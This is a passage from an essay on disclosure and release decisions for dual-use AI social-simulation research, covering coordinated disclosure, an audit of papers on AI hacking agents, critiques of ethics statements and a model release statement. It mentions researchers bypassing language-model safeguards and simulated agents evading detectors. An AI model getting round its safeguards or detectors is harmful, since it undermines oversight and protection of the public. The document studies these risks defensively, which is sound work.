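A more drastic approach is to make information secret from the moment anyone produces it, as a US law of 1946 did for information about making nuclear material. Wasil and colleagues point out that physical material is much easier to control this way than files, which people can copy many times before anyone removes them. They also draw a more encouraging lesson from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Similarly, researchers may accept limits on a few dangerous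 components more readily if the author shares the harmless ones generously.

### Reporting a dangerous capability before publishing it

Coordinated disclosure means warning defenders about a danger before the public hears of it. Security researchers already use it for software flaws. They tell the maker privately, and the details become public after the maker has prepared a fix. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar system, with three roles, for dangerous abilities in AI models.

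1. A finder, such as an AI company or an independent researcher, discovers the ability and reports it.
2. A coordinator, preferably within the US government, collects the reports and passes on the important ones.
3. Defenders, such as government agencies and AI companies, investigate and prepare countermeasures before the information becomes public.

Suppose a simulation team finds that its hostile agents can reliably avoid a type of detector that several platforms use. Without a coordinator, the team would have to identify every affected platform and find someone at each who would take the report seriously. A coordinator could do that work and also tell whether other teams had reported the same weakness.

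It is unclear whether a social simulation would qualify. O'Brien and colleagues start from a US government definition that lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade human control. They suggest considering persuasion, manipulation and political strategy as additions to future definitions, which would then cover much more of what influence simulators do. The current definition comes from a 2023 presidential order that also required some AI developers to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, removing the reporting duty that their proposal was meant to build on.

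A broader definition could bring in too many reports. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies unsure what to report may send too much to avoid liability and overwhelm the people who have to read it. Nearly any study of persuasion could qualify for reporting, so a coordinator would need a threshold, such as evidence from real people that a method works much better than existing ones.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

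Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about borrowing conclusions from computer security also applies to coordinated disclosure, because nobody can remove a public's fears the way a platform can fix a faulty rule. In its 2026 ethics guidelines, USENIX expects researchers to report vulnerabilities as soon as they find them unless they have strong reasons not to. USENIX notes that attackers may find the same flaw independently, so a researcher who tells nobody leaves users exposed.

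The kind of finding a simulation produces therefore affects who can respond to it and when an author can publish the details, as the invented examples in the table show.

| What the simulation finds | Who could act | Possible response | When to publish the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform does not check edited posts | The platform | Check them | After the change |
| A detector misses accounts that take turns posting | Several platforms | Retrain or replace the detector | After a fixed period, since some platforms may never act |
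| A city's emergency alerts arrive after a rumour has spread | The city | Send alerts earlier | After the change |
| Frightened parents believe a certain kind of rumour | Health officials, schools and journalists, each in part | Warn parents and answer their questions | No natural date; publish the general finding and judge the exact messages separately |

In the last case, health officials could prepare answers before anybody spreads the rumour, and platforms could watch for it. That makes it worthwhile to warn them privately, but a warning can't reliably make later publication safe. Some parents will never hear the officials' answers, others will not believe them, and new parents will face the same fears next year. An author who delays publishing the exact messages for 90 days, as some security researchers do with software flaws, may therefore find the public no less vulnerable afterwards.

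The risk that someone else will discover a software flaw is a strong reason to tell the maker quickly, because the maker can remove the danger for everyone. If the discovery is a persuasive message, the same risk is a reason to warn people who can prepare a response. But it is only a weak reason to publish the message itself, because those people can usually work from a description of the fear it exploits.

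An author who warns health officials should also tell them how strong the evidence is that real people would respond as the simulated ones did. A false alarm could waste their time, and a public warning about a rumour that nobody is spreading might introduce people to it.

### Who decides

Several people and organisations can influence a release, but each has authority over only part of it.

| Who | What they can do | What they may miss |
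|---|---|---|
| Authors | Choose what to release, usually before anyone else is involved | Risks outside their own expertise |
| Ethics boards | Require changes to research on people, or stop it | Simulations with no human participants, and misuse after publication |
| Programme committees | Reject a paper, or require authors to release artifacts | Anything already online |
| Funders | Attach conditions to a grant | Unfunded work, and risks the conditions don't mention |
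| Employers | Forbid publication or require approval, where contracts allow | Risks to the public that do not affect the employer |
| Governments | Enforce laws on matters such as personal data and exports | Most social simulations that use invented people |

Ethics boards mainly protect research participants, though people outside research might expect them to take charge of this decision. NeurIPS requires authors to go through their institution's ethics process if researchers or a technical system interact directly with people, which would cover Park and colleagues' interviews with 1,052 Americans. A simulation with a thousand invented personas has no participants, so a board may reasonably conclude that it has nothing to review.

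Even a board with authority over the interviews may have to ignore misuse of the finished simulator. Under US federal rules on research with human subjects, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the resulting knowledge as risks of the research. A board could therefore consider whether the interviews might embarrass a participant, but not whether a campaigner could use the results to manipulate an election. USENIX told authors in 2026 that board approval did not replace their own ethical analysis, partly because boards are not expected to understand computer security.

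Programme committees have the expertise to notice such risks, but they often see a paper too late. NeurIPS and USENIX let authors post a preprint before or during review. If the preprint links to the code, rejecting the paper can't prevent a dangerous release because the code is already public. Reviewers can prevent harm only if the author withholds the sensitive component until after they have reviewed it.

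Employers may consider the risk earlier, though not always to protect the public. When OpenAI declined to describe the architecture and training of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety, as Wasil and colleagues note. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. A funder is better placed to require an early plan for release, because it can act before the research begins and has less to gain from secrecy. But a funding condition about pathogens or participants' privacy will not apply to a set of prompts for fake accounts.

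The authors may therefore be the only people responsible for the decision. Suppose three researchers build an influence simulator in their spare time, use only invented personas, and put the paper and code online without submitting them anywhere. They have no participants for an ethics board to protect, no grant conditions and no programme committee. No one has to approve the release unless their employers have a policy on outside work or the release breaks a law.

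Leaving each team to decide alone also makes an unwise release more likely as the number of teams grows. Wasil and colleagues mention this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, in connection with AI development. Suppose five teams independently build the same dangerous component, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A team that suspects others have built something similar can reduce this risk by asking them why they have not published, without sending them the component. They may have noticed a danger that it missed.

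## What authors do, and how to write the release statement

When authors decide alone what to publish, their written explanation is often the only evidence of how they decided. It may be a paragraph on ethics at the end of the paper, a release plan in an appendix, or one line in a conference checklist. A detailed count of such explanations exists for a related field, research on AI agents that break into computers.

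### Fifty-four papers on hacking agents

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited papers that present AI agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. For the current version, they searched the publication database Scopus in June 2026 and kept 35 of 215 candidates. Because many papers in this field appear only as preprints, they also checked 186 papers that cite two early works, one of them their own, and kept another 19. They included a paper if its main contribution was an agent that carries out attacks and its authors had tested that agent. They excluded benchmarks and chatbots that only give advice.

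Happe coded each paper on eleven points, including whether the authors acknowledge that criminals could use the agent, whether they offer defenders any help, and whether they released the code. Happe discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

Half of the papers (27 of 54) released something an attacker could use. Of these, 21 published source code and 6 printed attack prompts in the paper. Happe and Cito describe the other 27 as having withheld these things, but only 4 of those refused to release code or restricted access for security reasons. The remaining 23 did not mention availability. The table separates the 4 from the 23, a split that Happe and Cito don't print. It follows from their counts, because they treat an explicit refusal as a concrete countermeasure and found concrete countermeasures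 in exactly 4 of the 27 papers.

| What the authors did | Papers | Recognised dual use | Concrete countermeasure | Any countermeasure, including generic advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released code or prompts | 27 | 19 (70%) | 4 (15%) | 11 (41%) |
| Refused or restricted access for security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 9 (39%) | 0 | 3 (13%) |
| All | 54 | 31 (57%) | 8 (15%) | 18 (33%) |

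Concrete countermeasures include refusing or restricting access, reporting a vulnerability to the people who can fix it, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Generic advice covers ordinary precautions, such as removing unneeded software. Happe and Cito print 17 as the overall total in the last column, but their groups add up to 18, which also matches their 33 per cent.

They report that 70 per cent of the papers that released code or prompts recognised dual use, compared with 44 per cent of the papers that withheld them. This is weak evidence that authors who publish their code think harder about misuse. Most of the papers counted as withholding never mentioned availability, and three of the four that refused for security reasons did recognise dual use. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in ten.

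The two groups have the same rate of concrete countermeasures, 15 per cent, but for different reasons. Among the papers that withheld something, the only concrete countermeasure was the withholding itself. The 23 silent papers may have unintentionally kept code from attackers.

The main finding of Happe and Cito's audit of 54 papers is that authors recognise dual use about four times as often as they report a concrete step against it. Of the 31 papers that recognised it, 15 reported no countermeasure. But 49 of the 54 described precautions for their own experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated network. Those precautions don't protect anyone once a stranger runs the agent elsewhere. Nine papers reported deliberately getting round a language model's safeguards, and none reported telling the company that makes the model. The audit can't detect steps that authors took but didn't write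 about, so Happe and Cito call these gaps in reporting and make no accusation about conduct.

### What carries over to simulations

These percentages can't be generalised to social simulations. Happe and Cito selected papers whose agents attack computers, so their sample excludes simulators of voters or rumours. A hacking agent is also mostly agent policy, so anyone who obtains it can point it at a new target. A social simulation also has personas, transition rules and a judge model, and the audit has no category for a persona that identifies a survey participant or a rule that predicts how a town will react. Security researchers have argued about disclosure since the 1990s, but researchers who simulate societies have no comparable tradition, so they might do better or worse than 15 per cent.

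The distinction between recognising a risk and acting on it also applies to simulations, as does much of the checklist that Happe and Cito derive from conference rules. The checklist requires authors to describe concrete misuse, weigh harms against benefits, explain why they went ahead, and list any harm they left unmitigated. Happe and Cito add two requirements of their own that suit simulations well. Authors should consider how better models could change the assessment, and they should report any bypass of a model's safeguards to its maker. The second requirement would apply to a simulation team that bypassed a commercial model's safeguards to generate propaganda. Happe and Cito doubt that conference rules will do much to close the gap between recognising risks and acting on them, because authors can satisfy most of the rules by describing possible harms.

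Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, add arguments to the audit but no new counts. They point out that developers lose control over what their agents can do, because users can replace the language model inside them. For example, cochise, a hacking agent that Happe and Cito built, reportedly became 16 to 25 times more successful with newer models. Happe and colleagues also imagine a developer whose safeguards work at release but fail against a later model that nobody could have foreseen. They think the developer would be hard to blame, even though the danger would be just as real.

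Researchers who publish hacking prototypes often write that the prototypes are too weak for real misuse. That claim can become false with the next generation of models, and so can a simulation author's claim that the hostile agents are unconvincing. A release statement should therefore name the exact models behind any such claim. Happe and colleagues recommend testing at least two models, to separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software. They also want tool authors to publish a list of the actions the software should refuse, the actions it can't prevent, and the ways somebody might modify it. Such a list would be useful for a simulator's hostile agents, whose prompts may contain a rule such as "never name a real person" that a user can delete in seconds.

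### The corruption study and its release plan

The release plan in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* conflicts with the paper's own warning about release. Its judge model rates each stretch of transcript from 0 to 5 on four scales, and the paper prints the weights. Abuse of entrusted power counts for 30 per cent, the link to private benefit for 25, concealment for 25 and the scale of the harm for 20. A stretch rated 4, 3, 3 and 2 on these scales has a weighted score of 1.2 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.4 = 3.1. A run counts as a governance failure if the judge detects corruption in at least one stretch with a weighted score of at least 3.0, a severity of at least 2 and a confidence of at least 70 out of 100.

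Printing these scoring parameters lets readers check them, and one of them is redundant. The judge derives the severity from the weighted score, and any weighted score of 3.0 or more converts to a severity of at least 3. The requirement of a severity of at least 2 therefore never excludes anything, provided the judge follows its conversion table. The thresholds would help a corrupt official only if a real auditor used the same rubric, so printing them seems right.

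The ethics section warns that people could use the transcripts and the list of corruption types "to rehearse evasion strategies". It recommends "restricted release practices for logs and prompts", but does not suggest who should have access or who should decide. The release plan, in an appendix, does not mention logs or prompts. It promises to publish the code, with access keys removed, under a licence still to be chosen, and supplies the configurations and commands for running it.

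Publishing the code would probably release both the prompts and the logs. The appendix already prints the template for each agent's main instruction, and the program fills in the institution's name and goal from its own lists. The program also saves a full record of every run, and a run of 40 steps should take two to five minutes. Anyone with the code and access to a language model could read the prompts at once and generate new logs the same day. In the appendix, the two researchers leave out excerpts from two innocent logs to avoid revealing role prompts and private messages, but the planned release would make that precaution pointless.

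The plan also doesn't name the simulator, built on Concordia, that produced all the results in the main table. The only simulation program it names is part of a reimplementation in AutoGen, another agent library, and the paper reports no results from that version. Unless the release also includes the Concordia version, outsiders would have the prompts but couldn't repeat the published runs.

The researchers could resolve this inconsistency in two ways. If they believe the logs could teach evasion, they could publish the code with the role goals replaced by harmless ones and put the original goals behind gated access. If they don't, they could publish everything and drop the recommendation. Before choosing, they would have to read the logs for methods of concealment that might work in a real ministry, and report whether they found any.

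### A good decision with a poor reason

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates prehistoric hunter-gatherers to find out which kinds of morality survive. Each run starts with eight agents, two of each moral type: selfish, devoted to family, cooperative with those who cooperate, and helpful to everyone. The agents hunt, gather, share food, have children, rob and fight. The team releases the agents' design and the simulated world for other researchers to extend.

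Full release looks like the right decision for Zhou and colleagues, but their ethics statement gives a weak reason for it. They describe the project as "a simulation study of ethics itself" and conclude that it does not raise the usual concerns about misuse. The subject of a simulation does not determine how people can use it. A simulation of honesty, for example, could help a fraudster find out which lies people believe. Zhou and colleagues had better reasons available. Their characters are invented, acts such as robbery are fixed commands that move health points from one character to another, and the free messages that agents write to each other mostly organise matters such as hunting.

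The statement also fits the results poorly. Zhou and colleagues write, for example, that readers might misinterpret the finding that selfish agents may outcompete moral ones when communication is very costly. But in the four runs with costly communication, selfish agents survived once, agents who helped everyone survived twice, and those who cooperated with cooperators survived three times. Only the family-minded agents did worse than the selfish ones. Authors often revise their experiments late and forget to update the ethics section, so a reviewer should check it against the results.

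### Three answers of "N/A"

Three simulation papers from 2026 answer "N/A" to the NeurIPS question about safeguards for risky releases. A reviewer can test such an answer by asking whether the stated reason would also be true of a dangerous simulator. If it would, the reason does not support the answer, even if the answer is correct.

The easiest release statement to accept is in *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026). They prove a theorem about when several learning systems that influence one another's data will settle down, and they release only the code for synthetic simulations that illustrate it. The work involves no language-model agents, personas or messages. They explain that they don't discuss effects on society because they see no direct path from the theorem to a harmful use. A reader could disagree, but their reasons for releasing the code and for omitting that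 discussion both depend on what the work contains.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, justify their answer by the type of file, saying that they release experiment code and measurements of synthetic agents, and no pretrained weights, scraped personal data or high-risk generative model. This justification fails the test, because a team that released prompts for a covert influence campaign could write the same sentence. Their answer is still correct. In the experiment, eight copies of one model spend 30 rounds discussing how to divide a public budget, and the researchers measure whether the discussion changes the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire. They could have justified their answer by writing that no agent has a hostile goal and that the only topics are a community grant and a fund for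 retraining workers.

In *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent does better when it adapts to how its opponent behaves. Their agents played 298,357 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion on a competition platform. They answer "N/A" in the checklist because they release a simulator made of equations, with no trained model and no raw conversations. That is a good reason for the simulator, but some of the opponents in the collected games were people. Zhang and colleagues state elsewhere in the checklist that they kept raw messages and participants' identities out of the release. Withholding that data is a safeguard, so "yes" with a pointer to that decision would have been more informative than "N/A".

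Their answer about effects on society is weaker because it gives no reason. They answer "no" and add only that the manuscript contains no such discussion. A system that chooses a sales message to suit the listener could obviously be misused, and the team had evidence that would have helped readers judge how serious that risk is. In persuasion games, adapting to the opponent raised the agents' ranking by an estimated 5.91 percentile points, but the confidence interval includes zero, so there may be no true effect.

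### How statements fail, and how a reviewer can tell

Judging by the hacking papers, authors commonly name a risk and do nothing about it. To detect this, a reviewer can list each risk the authors mention and look for a matching action, such as a file they removed or a condition they set. If deleting the ethics section would change nothing about the release, the section records no decision. Authors can accept a risk rather than eliminate it, if they say so and explain why the benefit justifies it.

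A second failure is the sentence "the prompts are available on reasonable request". A student can't tell from it whether to bother asking, and the author can refuse a critic and help a friend. An author with no criteria may also send the files to anyone who writes a convincing email. The reviewer should ask for the application form, the conditions of use and the name of the office that will answer requests after the author changes jobs. If none of these exists, the author has promised gated access without setting it up.

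Authors may also withhold something from the main text but leave it in an appendix or a code repository. The corruption study would do this if its researchers followed their plan as written. A reviewer can list the withheld items and search for each one in the supplementary files, configuration files, logs, old versions of the repository and any earlier preprint. Names of hostile agents make good search terms. A reviewer who finds a leak should tell the editor privately, because some conferences publish their reviews.

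Secrecy that protects a weak result is the hardest failure to detect. Suppose an author claims that hostile agents persuaded 40 per cent of a simulated town to believe a rumour, but withholds the agents' prompts, the number of runs and the result without hostile agents, citing safety. Only the prompts could help an attacker. Without the other two items, readers cannot tell whether the 40 per cent came from a single lucky run, or whether 38 per cent of the town would have believed the rumour anyway. The reviewer should ask what an attacker would do with each missing item. The reviewer can also request confidential access, or the same experiment with a harmless rumour, and an author with a sound result loses little by agreeing.

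If the material missing from a paper is not the dangerous material, that does not prove bad faith. The paper could be an unfinished working paper, as IO Factory may be. One sentence explaining why the material is missing would settle the matter.

### A model statement

The following statement is for an invented simulation of rumours in a town of 5,000 agents. Twelve hostile agents try to keep a false rumour spreading after officials correct it. The numbers are included only for the table below.

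> (1) We release the code, update rules, random seeds and invented personas for our town of 5,000 agents, and the prompts for ordinary residents. (2) We withhold the prompts and memories of the 12 hostile agents, and every log that quotes them. (3) Someone could run these prompts on real accounts to defend a false rumour against official corrections. (4) We found public prompts for spreading a rumour, but none for defending one against corrections. (5) A coding agent given this paper and the released files failed to rebuild the prompts in ten attempts, though a better agent might succeed. (6) The journal's reviewers read the withheld files and repeated one run. (7) Other readers can run the simulator with scripted attackers, which reproduces the direction of our main result but not its size. (8) Researchers and journalists may apply for the withheld files to the university archive, which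 publishes its criteria and replies within 30 days. (9) The archive will review this decision every March, and earlier if someone publishes an equivalent.

Sentences 3 to 6 draw on the five questions for judging a component, and the rest cover access and later changes.

| Sentence | Question it answers | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What can everyone have? | Download the files and start a run |
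| 2 | What is missing? | Search the released files for the hostile agents' names |
| 3 | Does the withheld part work outside the simulator, and what harm could it do? | Read the prompts and look for commands that only the simulator accepts |
| 4 | Is an equivalent already public? | Search for prompts that answer corrections |
| 5 | Can someone rebuild it from the rest? | Ask for the records of the ten attempts and the version of the coding agent |
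| 6 | Has anyone independent seen what the claim depends on? | Ask the editor which run the reviewers repeated, and what they found |
| 7 | What can ordinary readers confirm, and what must they take on trust? | Run the scripted version and compare the results |
| 8 | Who else may have the withheld part, and who decides? | Read the archive's criteria |
| 9 | When could the decision change? | Confirm that the archive has agreed to the yearly review |

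One of the five questions gets only a partial answer. Sentence 4 shows that prompts of this kind are scarce, but not that real campaigns find it difficult to defend a rumour against corrections. The author would need to give evidence of this difficulty in the body of the paper, perhaps from investigations of past campaigns. Sentence 6 can't be true when the author first submits the paper. The submitted version should say that the reviewers will receive the files, and the author should correct the sentence before publication to describe what they did.

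The statement provides for releasing the simulator but withholding the text that its hostile agents rely on. Red-teaming projects can similarly publish a method of attack while withholding the successful attacks they have collected.

Most simulations need much less than this. If the same town had no hostile agents and its residents could only pass on a rumour or ignore it, two sentences would be enough: "We release everything. The agents choose between two fixed commands, the personas are invented and we did not fit any rules to data on real people, so we know of no harmful use for these files outside the simulator." An author could give the same reasons for answering "N/A" in the NeurIPS checklist, and a reviewer could check each one against the files.
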